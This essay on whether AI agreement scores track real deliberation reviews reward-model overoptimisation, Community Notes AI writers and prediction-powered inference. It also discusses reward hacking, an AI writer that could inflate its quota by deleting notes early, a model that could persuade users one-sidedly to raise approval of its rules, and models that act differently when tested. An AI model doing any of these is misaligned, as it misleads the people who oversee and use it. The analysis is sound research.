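A similar problem can affect chatbot training. Developers often penalise a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, hoping to keep it where the scores are reliable. They measure this drift with KL divergence. Suppose the trained model gives an answer with a mistaken score of one million once in every 100,000 conversations. Its average score rises by ten, although the other 99,999 answers are no better than before. If the original model occasionally gave such an answer too, the drift is very small. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scoring errors are heavy-tailed, the average score can rise without limit in this way while the drift approaches zero.

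They then looked for heavy tails in two open-source reward models, which learn to predict people's ratings. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, and a deliberate search for text with an extremely high score found little to exploit. This is reassuring, but light-tailed scores do not prove that the errors are light-tailed, and other reward models may behave differently.

Kwa and colleagues also point out that a bounded score prevents the catastrophic form of this failure. Approval rates stop at 100% and Polis scores at 1, so neither can contain an error of a million. But a bounded score can still fail more mildly in the same way. Suppose a model wrongly forecasts 100% approval for one draft in every 1,000, regardless of its quality. If the company scores ten drafts, the chance that they include one of these mistakes is only 1%, but it rises to 63% with 1,000 drafts and is almost 100% with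 10,000. The company would then adopt a rule no better than one drawn at random, and worse than it would probably have chosen from only ten drafts.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which extra optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the tails of the error distribution determine which form occurs.

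### Reward models under pressure

The clearest experiment on this problem uses reward models like the one that scored drafts for Bakker and colleagues. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how well a language model satisfies people's real preferences as it gets better at scoring highly on a reward model. Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of the public. They trained smaller reward models to predict its scores, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones.

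As optimisation continued, the imitation's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When the researchers generated many answers and kept the one with the highest score, this formula described the large model's score well:

R = d(α − βd)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, so it measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the original model's. The constant α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly it wears off. The score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself in response to the scores, followed a slightly different curve that also rose and then fell.

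Noise alone cannot explain the fall, because under the assumptions of the best-of-1,000 example, a higher score always goes with a higher expected true value. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart, because the optimised answers no longer resembled those the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are usually better and keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

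Larger reward models and more training data both improved the results. A penalty on KL divergence did not improve the balance between drift and quality, and its effect was similar to stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues also calculated, without testing it, that collecting fresh ratings during training should reduce the later decline, though not the part of the gap that comes from noise.

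Because a model stood in for the public, the experiment cannot show how soon real people's approval would start to fall. The researchers also acknowledge that human ratings may differ from what the raters want, a problem their design leaves out. The difference could be large for public decisions, since a person who rates a rule alone in a minute may think differently after discussing it with someone it would harm.

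### Community Notes and AI writers

Community Notes is the nearest thing to a test of these ideas outside the laboratory. Volunteers on X write short notes to add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. The core of the algorithm predicts how rater *u* will rate note *n*:

rating = μ + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>u</sub>f<sub>n</sub>

The first two terms are the average rating and the rater's general generosity. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's slant. If only right-leaning raters like a note, this product can account for their ratings, and i<sub>n</sub>, the note's general helpfulness, stays low. i<sub>n</sub> rises when raters on both sides like the note, because the product cannot account for that. A note appears publicly once its helpfulness passes a threshold. Like the Polis score, the method rewards agreement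 across groups, but it places raters on a continuous scale instead of sorting them into groups.

Since September 2025, outsiders have been able to run AI writers that propose notes, while people still do the rating. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the largest of these writers in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Their team built it at SpaceXAI, the company behind Community Notes. An earlier system, Supernotes, combined several proposed notes into a better one, but its developers tested it only with recruited participants.

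Almost every stage of the new writer is designed to earn helpful ratings. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a note that people will rate as helpful. Two others draft notes, one of them with extra training on what people previously found helpful. Other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to be rated helpful. After publication, the software monitors the ratings and deletes notes that are rated poorly, sometimes after only three ratings.

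In June 2026, this writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that earned helpful status, while using only 22% of volunteers' ratings. The daily number of helpful notes on X rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. If helpful status is a good sign of quality, optimising for an agreement score produced a large public benefit.

It is harder to tell whether the notes are also accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, but that finding predates AI writers. They judge their own AI writer by the ratings its notes receive. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) provide the best evidence on errors. They ran a different AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

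Neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones on a scale from 0 to 1. Left-leaning raters showed a similar preference, but among right-leaning raters the advantage was only about 0.01. The AI notes also cited more credible sources. Raters who did not find a note fully helpful called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% and 22.6%). They called AI notes unnecessary much more often (36.6% and 25.7%), often because the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion as if it were a factual claim.

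Raters scored the AI notes higher and did not judge them less accurate. But raters can miss a convincing mistake, and Li and Bakker had not trained their AI writer on past ratings. Their results are therefore limited evidence of what happens to accuracy when developers optimise much harder for helpfulness, as Miller and colleagues do.

The data are even less informative about whether the notes are becoming more alike. A single AI writer now supplies more than half of the helpful notes, and its developers train it on what raters liked before, so this could easily happen. Li and Bakker treat the effect on diversity as an open question. Miller and colleagues report that 42% of posts with a helpful note had no human proposal, and they interpret this as a sign that volunteers were satisfied with the AI note. Some volunteers may instead have stopped writing because the AI usually proposes a note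 first. People still contribute a good deal, since 30% of posts with a helpful note had no AI proposal.

Optimisation has had one measurable drawback. On the largest feed of candidate posts, the forecasting model discards about 83% of posts before anyone drafts a note. The full feed contained 73.4% of the posts that received a helpful note from a human, but only 55.8% remained after filtering. The model discards some posts because too few people will see them to produce the ten or so ratings a note needs. This saves volunteers' time, but a false claim that circulates only among blind users could easily go without a note.

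An AI writer can also raise its daily quota by deleting notes that raters are rejecting. X sets the quota using a hit rate, roughly the writer's helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, divided by all its notes. Suppose a writer submits 100 notes, of which 20 are rated helpful, 10 are rated unhelpful and the rest remain undecided. Its hit rate is 10%, which allows it 50 notes a day. If it had deleted the 10 bad notes before raters finished rejecting them, and they still counted as submissions but not as unhelpful, its hit rate would be 20% and its quota 500. The writer would be no better at writing notes, although deleting bad ones early does spare volunteers some work. Miller and colleagues count deletions as low-quality outcomes in their own evaluation, so deletions don't inflate their results.

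Raters can also manipulate the scores. Fake votes from one side accomplish less under this algorithm than in a simple count, because a note needs support from people who usually disagree. But *Gaming Consensus* (2026) shows that coordinated accounts can fabricate such support in the core algorithm, and X has added safeguards against this. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) finds that bad-faith raters can also reduce the number of notes published for a group they target. Neither paper shows that anyone has used these weaknesses to change what the public sees.

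### Raising approval by changing minds

A system that talks to people can raise approval of its own rules by persuading them, without fooling a forecasting model or faking a vote. Suppose 45% of users accept a rule that lets their chatbot volunteer political opinions. The company has the chatbot explain the rule's advantages whenever someone asks about it, and a year later 55% accept it. The rule is the same, but the company can now say that a majority supports it.

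Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that this problem is general. What people want depends partly on the systems they use, so a system that satisfies their current preferences may be satisfying preferences it helped create. They also argue that the most serious Goodhart effects arise because people respond to being measured. This is a position paper and has no experiment of its own.

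Hewitt and colleagues' work on DeliberationBench gives experimental evidence for the first step, that conversations with chatbots can shift political opinion. But the experiment used general-purpose models, so it does not show how far a model trained to win approval for its own rules could shift opinion.

Such a model could win approval for a rule without lying, for example by mentioning the user who appreciates a declared leaning and leaving out the blind user's objection. If developers rewarded the model whenever users later approved of the rule, training would favour explanations that persuaded them, whether or not those explanations were fair.

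A defender could fairly reply that citizens' assemblies also change people's minds, and nobody dismisses their final votes as worthless. If the chatbot has told people something true and important, the 55% approval may be better informed than the earlier 45%. But in an assembly, opponents of the rule get time to answer, and the organisers don't choose arguments for the result they produce. An approval rate alone cannot show whether users heard the other side.

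### How much of this anyone has shown

None of these studies tests whether optimising a procedure for perceived legitimacy makes it less fair. Gao and colleagues measured a model's preferences, and Community Notes raters judge whether a note is helpful, not whether a decision is legitimate. It is reasonable to expect fairness scores to fail in similar ways, but this is an inference.

Anthis and colleagues found that participants preferred less cooperative delegates. This suggests that if a company made every delegate pushier to maximise satisfaction, users could be happier with their own delegates while the discussion got worse for everyone. The researchers did not observe this, because they did not adjust the delegates in response to satisfaction scores.

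A direct test would not be very expensive. Researchers could run several rounds of small group discussions and, after each round, switch the AI moderator to whichever instructions had earned the highest fairness ratings. Observers who did not know the ratings could record the share of objections that received an answer. If the ratings rose while that share fell, the test would show that fairness ratings can stop tracking legitimacy when a moderator is optimised for them. If both rose, critics would have less reason to worry.

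Defenders of agreement scores can argue that most existing systems select too weakly to do much harm. The Habermas Machine picks each finalist from only 16 drafts. Under the assumptions of the best-of-1,000 example, the winner would still be about 1.2 standard deviations better than the average draft. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, moderate optimisation improved the large model's score. People also rank the finalists themselves, so they can reject a draft that won by luck.

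This is a good defence of the Habermas Machine, but a weaker one of a company that searches thousands of drafts or trains each new model on the same score. The company would not notice when it had optimised too far, because its own score would still be rising. Gao and colleagues could see the peak only because they had the large model's judgments to compare with, and to make a similar comparison the company would need new judgments from real people.

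Elections can also be gamed. Politicians win votes with vague slogans and persuasive advertising, and some draw district boundaries to suit themselves. Few people would abolish elections for that reason, so it would be unfair to demand that agreement scores be incorruptible. But rival candidates have a strong motive to expose cheating, and voters can remove the winner at the next election. A company that calculates its own approval score may be the only one able to notice that something is wrong, and it has little reason to check.

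A more promising defence is to use scores only for diagnosis. If a low score leads to a discussion and a high score brings no reward, people have less reason to inflate the scores. The incentive to inflate would be much stronger for Frazier and Reddie's public reasoning fidelity, because government agencies would give preference to high-scoring models.

Even a diagnostic score can become a target once people's reputations depend on it. Gasser and colleagues, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, recall that Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect an emissions test and change how the car ran until the test was over. They think AI models could learn to do something similar without being told to. They advise checking repeatedly whether a measure still tracks what it was meant to track, and watching for signs of decay, such as scores that suddenly approach the maximum or improve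 while real results do not. A chatbot company should be suspicious if predicted approval rises with every revision of its rule on political opinions but blind users keep complaining about the same commentary.

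## Whether a perfect prediction of agreement would be enough

Goodhart's law is a problem only for scores that can be wrong. Suppose a company has a model that predicts without error what a citizens' assembly would decide on any question. The model predicts that 100 citizens drawn by lot would spend 19 days on whether a chatbot should volunteer political opinions, then vote 62 to 38 against it. The company immediately adopts that decision as its rule without convening the assembly. This saves €1.8 million and most of a year, but philosophers would disagree about whether the company has skipped something important.

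### Whether there is one answer to predict

The example assumes that an assembly would reach the same decision every time it was held. According to *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?*, by the political theorist Hélène Landemore, the sociologist Dominique Schnapper argues that even the same people would decide differently if another member spoke first and tilted the agenda. If Schnapper is right, the best possible forecast is a probability. Perhaps 70 of every 100 assemblies would forbid the chatbot to volunteer opinions and 30 would allow it. Someone at the company would then have to decide whether 70% is enough, whereas a real assembly settles the matter by voting.

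Landemore thinks a large enough random group is a good guide to what everyone would conclude, but she acknowledges that hardly anyone has tested whether parallel assemblies agree. The closest case is France's Great National Debate of 2019, which included regional assemblies of about 100 people drawn by lot. On the environment, 12 of 18 assemblies called for a new form of democratic governance to manage the green transition. That agreement is striking, but the idea was broad and a third of the assemblies did not call for it. The organisers also showed members an hour-long presentation of the debate's provisional results on the first night. This could have pushed the assemblies in the same direction, though Landemore doubts it had much influence.

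Even if every assembly would have voted as predicted, the company would still need a reason to treat the prediction as an actual vote.

### Hypothetical and actual consent

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. In one of his examples, a man who does not know what his painting is worth would have sold it for $100 on Monday. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. Nobody can demand the painting for $100 on Wednesday, even if he would certainly have accepted that price on Monday.

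Dworkin was discussing Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Dworkin accepted that such a choice might help show that the principles are fair. But then the reason to follow them is that they are fair, and the imagined agreement adds no obligation. By the same argument, the 62 predicted votes may be good evidence that the chatbot rule is sensible, but they do not bind a user who objects to it.

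Hypothetical consent seems to matter in some cases. Surgeons may operate on an unconscious patient if she would have agreed, but they wrong her by giving her a treatment her religion forbids. In 2017, the philosopher David Enoch explained why hypothetical consent matters only sometimes by separating two values that people call autonomy. The first is sovereignty, or having the last word over one's own life, which only actual consent respects. The second is non-alienation, or living in line with one's deepest commitments. Hypothetical consent can serve non-alienation because it shows what those commitments support.

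On Enoch's account, a company could have a good reason to use a forecast of one person's preferences when it sets up a chatbot for her. If the model predicts that a blind user would hate unrequested commentary, leaving it out respects her values. Asking her would be better, since she is conscious and reachable, but the forecast is a decent default until someone does. A rule for the whole public is harder to justify this way, because people are disputing who should make the final decision.

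However, consent only partly distinguishes an assembly from a forecast. If 100 people vote on behalf of a country of 300 million, almost none of the people who have to live with the rule have agreed to anything. For them, the vote is evidence, as a forecast would be, of what people like them would think after deliberating. Landemore herself describes a well-run random assembly as a good simulation of the wider public's judgment.

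### Lafont's objection to shortcuts

Cristina Lafont accepts this comparison and thinks it counts against assemblies too. She objects to any political shortcut that asks citizens to defer blindly to people whose decisions they cannot control, whether experts or fellow citizens chosen by lot. An assembly's members resemble the public when they arrive, but after 19 days of evidence and argument they know more than their neighbours and may hold views their neighbours reject. Better deliberation may therefore make them less like the public.

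The company could therefore tell a user who likes opinionated chatbots that she would have changed her mind if she had taken part in the assembly. That may be true, but she didn't take part and hasn't changed her mind. The company could tell her the same thing after a perfect forecast, so Lafont's objection is a poor reason to prefer a single assembly to a forecast of it. The objection supports a wider public debate in which the user might hear the arguments and be persuaded.

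Landemore answers part of this worry with evidence that assemblies stay close to public opinion. In Ireland's 2018 referendum, about two thirds of voters supported ending the constitutional ban on abortion, nearly the same share as in the assembly. In France, pollsters tested 14 major proposals from a citizens' convention on the climate, and all but one had majority support. The close match in Ireland shows that the assembly was a good guide to public opinion, but it doesn't show that the other voters would have been content without a referendum.

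She would also involve far more people. She suggests that deliberation might count as mass participation if 10–15% of the population took part in rotating random assemblies, which in France would mean roughly seven to ten million people, though she calls the percentage somewhat arbitrary. Everyone else would at least have had a chance of being selected, which a forecast doesn't offer.

Lafont's remedy relies partly on courts, where an ordinary citizen can challenge a law. Landemore finds this surprisingly elitist, since a few appointed judges do the deliberating. The complaint is fair if the aim is for more people to deliberate. But a lawsuit also lets one person force the authorities to respond, which neither an assembly's vote nor a forecast of that vote does.

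### Six democratic values

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) set aside the objection that AI agents predict voters badly and ask what would be wrong with agents that worked well. They judge such agents by six values that democratic institutions serve. The right-hand column below applies those values to the company's perfect forecast.

| Value | What it involves | Under a perfect forecast |
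|---|---|---|
| Equality | Citizens have an equal right to contribute to decisions | The model can weigh everyone's views equally, but nobody contributes |
| Authorisation | People control those who act on their behalf and hold them to account | Missing |
| Participation | Citizens exercise civic virtue by taking part | Missing |
| Conciliation | Opponents find compromises, and losers have reason to accept defeat | The compromise remains, but losers have less reason to accept it |
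| Transformation | People change their views by engaging with opponents | The model predicts the changes, but nobody goes through them |
| Collective intelligence | Many minds make better decisions than a few | Preserved |

The thought experiment in the last row makes the generous assumption that the model foresees everything people would have contributed. This sets aside Lazar and Manuali's doubts about whether AI agents would be as varied in their thinking as the citizens they represent, and whether they would uncover the facts that political opponents dig up about each other.

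Even a perfect prediction of agreement would not solve the problem of giving losers a reason to accept the result. Someone who loses a show of hands has watched the procedure and can count the hands. Lazar and Manuali think this gives her a strong, though not decisive, reason to accept the result. But if a company tells her that its model put her side at 38 votes, she has to take the company's word for it. Even if the model is perfect, she cannot distinguish it from one that the company has quietly adjusted. Lazar and Manuali want conflicts of interest to be settled by procedures that are "fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable", and they doubt that language models can ever qualify.

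This seems the most serious practical objection, because no improvement in accuracy would remove it. A long public record of correct forecasts would help, but the company could build one only by holding real assemblies and comparing the results with its forecasts.

Lazar and Manuali think the experiment with AI representatives is worth running, and they point out that politicians often represent their voters badly too. But they don't want anyone to mistake a more faithful record of people's preferences for the whole of democracy.

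### Being heard and learning to govern

Replacing deliberation with a forecast could take something from the people who would have deliberated, even if it predicted their decision correctly. Pressly observes in *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human* that scholars have paid little attention to how AI affects the experience of citizenship, compared with its effects on policymaking and representation. The title imitates a caller trying to get past an automated phone system, who might want to speak to a person even if the machine could have given the right answer.

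The blind user is in a similar position if the company tells her that the forecast already accounts for her objection. That may be true, but she has not raised it with anyone, and nobody has had to reply. An essay in The Renovator by someone who builds digital democracy in Taiwan describes democracy as the practice of being present together, with each person feeling heard.

The feeling is probably not enough, since Anthis and colleagues' participants were fairly satisfied with discussions in which every other speaker was an AI agent. A human assembly member who hears the blind user's complaint can change her vote because of it. If she doesn't, she has to live with having ignored it. When a system only predicts, even accurately, that she would have changed her vote, nobody has to act on the complaint or live with ignoring it.

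Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* objects instead that predicting decisions does nothing to help people develop as citizens. It draws on Alexis de Tocqueville, who studied American democracy in the 1830s. Tocqueville thought juries were slower than judges and more likely to make mistakes about the law, but he valued them because jurors learned to take responsibility for their judgments. If a machine that perfectly predicted verdicts replaced juries, it would repeat their mistakes without teaching anyone that responsibility.

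Ancient Athens gave this education to a large share of its citizens, although it excluded women, slaves and foreigners. According to the Cosmos Institute, about 30,000 men had full political rights. They could attend an assembly some forty times a year, and most spent a year on the council that set its agenda. Modern mini-publics train far fewer people. At the OECD's rate of 25 mini-publics a year, even panels of 100 would train only 2,500 people across all the countries it counted. Cancelling one assembly on chatbots would therefore do little damage to a nation's civic education. The argument is a much stronger defence of juries, local councils and other bodies that many people join.

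The Cosmos Institute worries more about the long run. It accepts that AI may make political institutions more efficient and even more legitimate, but fears this will entrench the habit of treating citizens as sources of preferences. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* similarly holds that a society builds civic capacity when many people practise deliberation over a long time. It distinguishes tools that strengthen people's abilities from tools that replace them, and notes that the same tool can do either, depending on the setting. A company that acts on the forecast replaces deliberation with it, whereas a teacher could ask a class to find the weakest argument in it.

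### The case for acting on the forecast

Democratic instrumentalists such as Richard Arneson could question the value of 19 days of meetings that could not change the rule. If unrequested political commentary misleads people, a company that acts on the forecast spares them nearly a year of it. Instrumentalists can also count civic education and public trust among a procedure's results, so they can accept much of what the critics say without agreeing that procedure matters in itself.

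A model that perfectly predicts an assembly's decisions also reproduces its mistakes, so the case for relying on the forecast depends on assemblies deciding well.

Landemore has long argued that inclusive deliberation improves decisions because it pools what different people know. In her introduction, she suggests that a forecast of mass deliberation could bring benefits of this kind that outweigh concerns about legitimacy "up to a point", but she does not argue for this claim. Elsewhere in the paper, she rejects AI summaries of people's raw opinions as a substitute for mass deliberation, because in her theory the legitimacy of laws comes from the exchange of reasons. The two positions are compatible if the model predicts what people would think after deliberating, but she would still have to explain how a deliberation that never took place could confer legitimacy.

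Her best answer may lie in her own thought experiment about deliberation among all 67 million people in France. She imagines dividing them into 670,000 assemblies of 100 and reshuffling the members until everyone has met everyone else. Each person would meet at most 99 others per round, so this would take at least about 677,000 rounds, or more than 1,800 years at one round a day. Since nobody could complete that deliberation, a forecast of it would not deprive anyone of it. The people in the forecast would be more like the unconscious patient, whom nobody can ask, than the man with the painting, whom a buyer could have asked on Monday.

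Contractualists have a further reason to take predicted agreement seriously. They hold, roughly, that conduct is right if it follows principles that people would agree to under suitable conditions. Hypothetical agreement can therefore be a test of conduct without being treated as an actual contract. Sydney Levine and colleagues applied this idea to AI in 2025. An AI system cannot negotiate every decision with everyone it affects, so they want it to approximate the agreements that rational parties would reach, using shortcuts that give up some accuracy to save effort. A chatbot might follow a standing rule for a routine question about tax policy, and work through different people's likely objections only when a question is unfamiliar.

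Predicting agreement suits a system that handles a million political conversations a week, and it is an approximation by design. But Levine and colleagues want to approximate an agreement between rational parties, and an actual assembly may be tired, badly briefed or prejudiced. Even a perfect prediction of its vote could be a poor guide to what contractualists care about. Contractualism also doesn't settle who may overrule the chatbot, even though it offers guidance on how the chatbot should treat people.

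### Testing both cases against coercion

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine both kinds of argument by comparing public decisions about AI's values with decisions by moral experts. Reasonable people disagree about values, and nobody can prove who is right, so experts cannot justify a rule by showing that it is correct. Democracy is supposed to provide a political justification instead, based on everyone affected having had a say.

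They think the usual arguments for democracy based on its good results are incomplete. Condorcet's theorem, for example, might support a vote among experts as much as one among citizens, and its assumption that there is a correct answer is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty that made democracy attractive.

The more promising argument, in their view, is that AI systems can coerce people. Suppose an assistant refuses to order meat because its rules forbid it. Whoever wrote the rules has restricted what the user can do. For this to justify public control over AI's values, Steingrüber and Baum think four things must be true:

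1. An AI system's rules can coerce its users.
2. The coercion would be unjustified without some special defence.
3. A democratic procedure can supply that defence.
4. Decisions by experts cannot avoid or justify the coercion.

They see difficulties with all four. A user who can easily order meat through another assistant is no more coerced than a customer of a vegan supermarket who can shop elsewhere. If several good chatbots have different rules about political opinions, no single company's rule forces anything on anyone. The blind user may be in a different position, because she cannot avoid a chatbot's commentary by switching if it is the only one that works properly with her screen reader, or if a benefits office requires her to use it.

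The third condition is a problem for both assemblies and forecasts. Someone has to justify the rules of a democratic procedure before the procedure can justify anything else. If the vote went 62 to 38, as the company forecasts, a ban on volunteered opinions would pass under majority rule but fail if the assembly required a two-thirds majority, and the forecast cannot show which threshold is right. Steingrüber and Baum also worry that people with very different values may agree on too little to regulate an AI system, and even a perfect prediction of their views would not increase their agreement.

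A forecast of agreement also gives nobody a say. If democracy justifies coercion by giving everyone affected a say, a forecast cannot justify it. An assembly gives a say only to its members, so it too needs a further link to the public, such as an equal chance of selection or a referendum. But if users can easily go elsewhere, there is little coercion to justify, and the lack of a say matters much less.

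As for the fourth condition, experts could reduce coercion by making sure that people can choose between differently aligned systems. They could also use a decision rule designed for moral uncertainty. One such rule, known as maximising expected choiceworthiness, scores each option *a* by

E(a) = Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> v<sub>i</sub>(a)

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that moral view *i* is correct, and *v*<sub>i</sub>(a) is how good option *a* is according to that view. Suppose the experts give a 60% probability to the view that candour is especially valuable and 40% to the view that political influence is dangerous.

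| Option | Candour view (60%) | Influence view (40%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer political opinions | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Withhold them | 4 | 6 | 4.8 |

The chatbot should then withhold its opinions, even though the view that favours volunteering them is more likely to be right. This is a reasoned way to decide without consulting anyone, but it gives a great deal of power to whoever fills in the table. If the experts changed the −20 to −2, the scores would be 5.2 and 4.8, and the chatbot would volunteer its opinions. Citizens could reasonably ask why the experts get to choose the numbers.

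Steingrüber and Baum conclude that relying only on experts or only on the public may not be enough. They lean towards combining the two, with safeguards to keep any one AI system from becoming unavoidable. Those safeguards would protect the blind user whichever method produced the rule.

### Organised publics and moral experts

The arguments so far mostly treat a well-run assembly as the standard to match, but political thinkers in the tradition of John Dewey and Jane Addams think democracy depends on lasting groups, such as unions, churches, parties and patients' associations, in which people work out what they want and bargain with rivals they will meet again. Losers keep following the rules because they can organise and hope to win next time. A forecast of what 100 strangers would conclude contributes little to this, and a temporary assembly contributes only somewhat more.

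*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* describes the reform of the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. Patients on the waiting list had reason to think the old system unfair. After at least a decade and many rounds of consultation, experts, patients and advocates arrived at a formula that weighs ten variables, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it. A perfect model could have predicted the final formula at the start, and adopting it then might have saved lives. But the groups would not have learned to deal with one another, and patients who lost out would have had less reason to accept a formula that nobody had fought for on their behalf.

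Organised groups could also help people whom an assembly misses. If one person in a thousand uses a screen reader, a simple lottery for 100 seats has a 90% chance of selecting none of them. The assembly might then never consider unrequested commentary as an accessibility problem, and a perfect forecast of its decision would contain the same oversight. An association of blind people could take the complaint to the company directly. But groups differ enormously in money and influence, and people without an organisation may get nothing. Herbert Blumer saw this inequality as a fact that pollsters ignored, but many people would see it as a reason to choose an assembly by lottery.

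Other critics doubt that agreement should determine an AI system's values at all. Supporters of what Steingrüber and Baum call epistocratic approaches would rely on moral philosophy or people with moral expertise, since the public can agree on something terrible. In 427 BCE, the Athenian Assembly voted to kill the men of Mytilene, a city that had rebelled, and acting on a perfect prediction of that vote would have meant ordering the same killings.

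The Athenians debated the matter again the next day and reversed their decision, just in time. Believers in moral expertise can cite the first vote in their favor, while democrats can cite the second. On either reading, the story is a reason not to treat a single decision as final, and a company that acts on a predicted vote the same afternoon leaves no time to reconsider.

### Where the two sides disagree

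If a government cancelled an election because a perfect poll had already shown who would win, the candidate voters wanted would take office, yet most people would be outraged. One explanation is that citizens lose something when they no longer make the decision, even if the result is the same. An instrumentalist, who values elections for their effects, can instead explain the outrage by pointing out that the result matches the voters' wishes only as long as the government chooses to follow the poll, and that voters have lost their means of removing a government that stops following it.

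Separating these explanations requires imagining a government that was certain to follow the poll forever. Some people would then withdraw their objection and others would not, and it is hard to see what argument could change either group's mind. The disagreement matters less in practice than it seems to, because no AI company can guarantee that it will always follow its forecasts. Both sides have reason to object if the company can ignore its forecasts whenever they become inconvenient.

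Authorship also seems to matter more for some decisions than others. Few people would mind if a building manager set the office thermostat by an accurate prediction of how the staff would vote. Lazar and Manuali write that equality and authorisation matter much more when a state uses force than when a company sets conversational norms for chatbots, and they see little harm in experimenting with such norms. But which of two arguments a chatbot mentions first could influence an election if it makes the same choice in millions of conversations about abortion law, even though a forecast looks adequate for making that choice in a single conversation. How much a decision matters therefore depends on how many people it reaches and whether they can avoid it, as well as on what happens in one conversation.

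People also disagree about what to compare the forecast with. Compared with an assembly, it lacks participants, public reasons that somebody has to defend, and a result that losers can check. But it looks much better than a private decision by company staff, who also give the public no say and may not even know what the public would want. Even Leike did not want his simulated mini-publics to replace democratic processes.

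A forecast of agreement should be compared with the realistic alternatives. Nobody will convene an assembly to decide whether a vaccine question counts as politically contested in one conversation, so the alternatives there are a rule written by staff and the model's own judgment. An accurate forecast would be a clear improvement on both. The general rule about volunteering opinions is different, because a large company could afford an assembly on it. The company can't justify using a forecast instead by saying that it never planned to hold an assembly and that the forecast replaces only its own staff. It chose not to consult people, and that choice doesn't prove that a forecast is the best they could have had.

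## What can tie the scores to real deliberation

A company that relies on forecasts for borderline cases can still use anchors, which are checks, rights or powers that tie an agreement proxy to what real people decide. Statistical anchors use a few human judgments to correct many simulated ones. They can make a score more accurate, but the company still decides what to do with it. Institutional anchors, such as a right to have a person hear a complaint, give people outside the company some power over the decision.

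### Correcting a simulation with human answers

Suppose the rule against volunteering political views doesn't settle thousands of borderline conversations, such as those where a user asks about a vaccine. A simulated public judges 10,000 of them and approves of the chatbot's answer in 70%. The margin of error from random sampling is less than a percentage point. But the simulated public may consistently approve too readily, and simulating more cases would not reveal this.

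The company therefore has people judge another 200 conversations, drawn at random from the same pool, and runs the simulation on those too. People approve of 58% of the answers and the simulation approves of 71%. The simulation overstates approval by 13 points on these cases, so the company subtracts 13 points from 70% and gets 57%.

This method is called prediction-powered inference. For an average, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the formula

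estimate = (1/N) Σ<sub>j</sub> f<sub>j</sub> + (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> (y<sub>i</sub> − f<sub>i</sub>)

The first part is the simulated average over the *N* = 10,000 cases. The second is the average difference between the human judgment *y* and the simulated judgment *f* on the *n* = 200 cases that have both. The second part removes the simulation's average error, so the corrected estimate is right on average however bad the simulation is.

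A bad simulation can still make the estimate less precise. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in an estimate, is

SE = √( Var(y − f)/n + Var(f)/N )

Because *N* is so large, nearly all of the standard error comes from how much the difference between people and the simulation varies from case to case. Suppose they disagree on 62 of the 200 cases (31%), with the simulation approving 44 answers that people rejected and rejecting 18 that people approved. The standard error is then about 3.9 points, worse than the 3.5 points the company would get by ignoring the simulation and using only the 200 human answers.

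Now suppose the simulation and people disagree on only 30 cases, or 15%, and the simulation is more generous in 28 of them. It is still 13 points too generous overall, but the standard error falls to about 2.6. A simulation can therefore be badly biased and still useful, as long as its errors mostly go the same way. In this example, it helps only when it disagrees with people on fewer than about 26% of cases.

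In *PPI++* (2023), Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic improve the method by giving the simulation a weight, which the software calculates from how useful the simulated answers are. A weight of 0 ignores the simulation and a weight of 1 gives the original method. In the example, the best weights are about 0.37 for the poor simulation and 0.75 for the better one.

| Method | Standard error with 31% disagreement | Standard error with 15% disagreement |
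|---|---|---|
| Human answers alone | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Original correction | 3.9 points | 2.6 points |
| Weighted correction | 3.3 points | 2.5 points |

With the weighted version, the better simulation is worth about 190 extra human judgments and the poor one about 27. The poor simulation no longer does any harm, but the company could easily have paid for 27 more human judgments instead.

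### How much the correction helps

Real simulations have been closer to the poor one. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The result was no more precise than 11,275 human decisions alone would have given.

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tried the method on American survey questions about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court, with 100 human answers to each. Without correction, the simulated averages were wrong by 35–86%, depending on how the researchers prompted or trained the models. The weighted correction reduced the error to about 3–5%, mostly because of the 100 human answers. The simulations received average weights between 0.05 and 0.3, and they added as much information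 as one to seven more human answers on average, and 14 at best. When the researchers gave the simulations full weight, the combined data was only as informative as 57–68 human answers alone.

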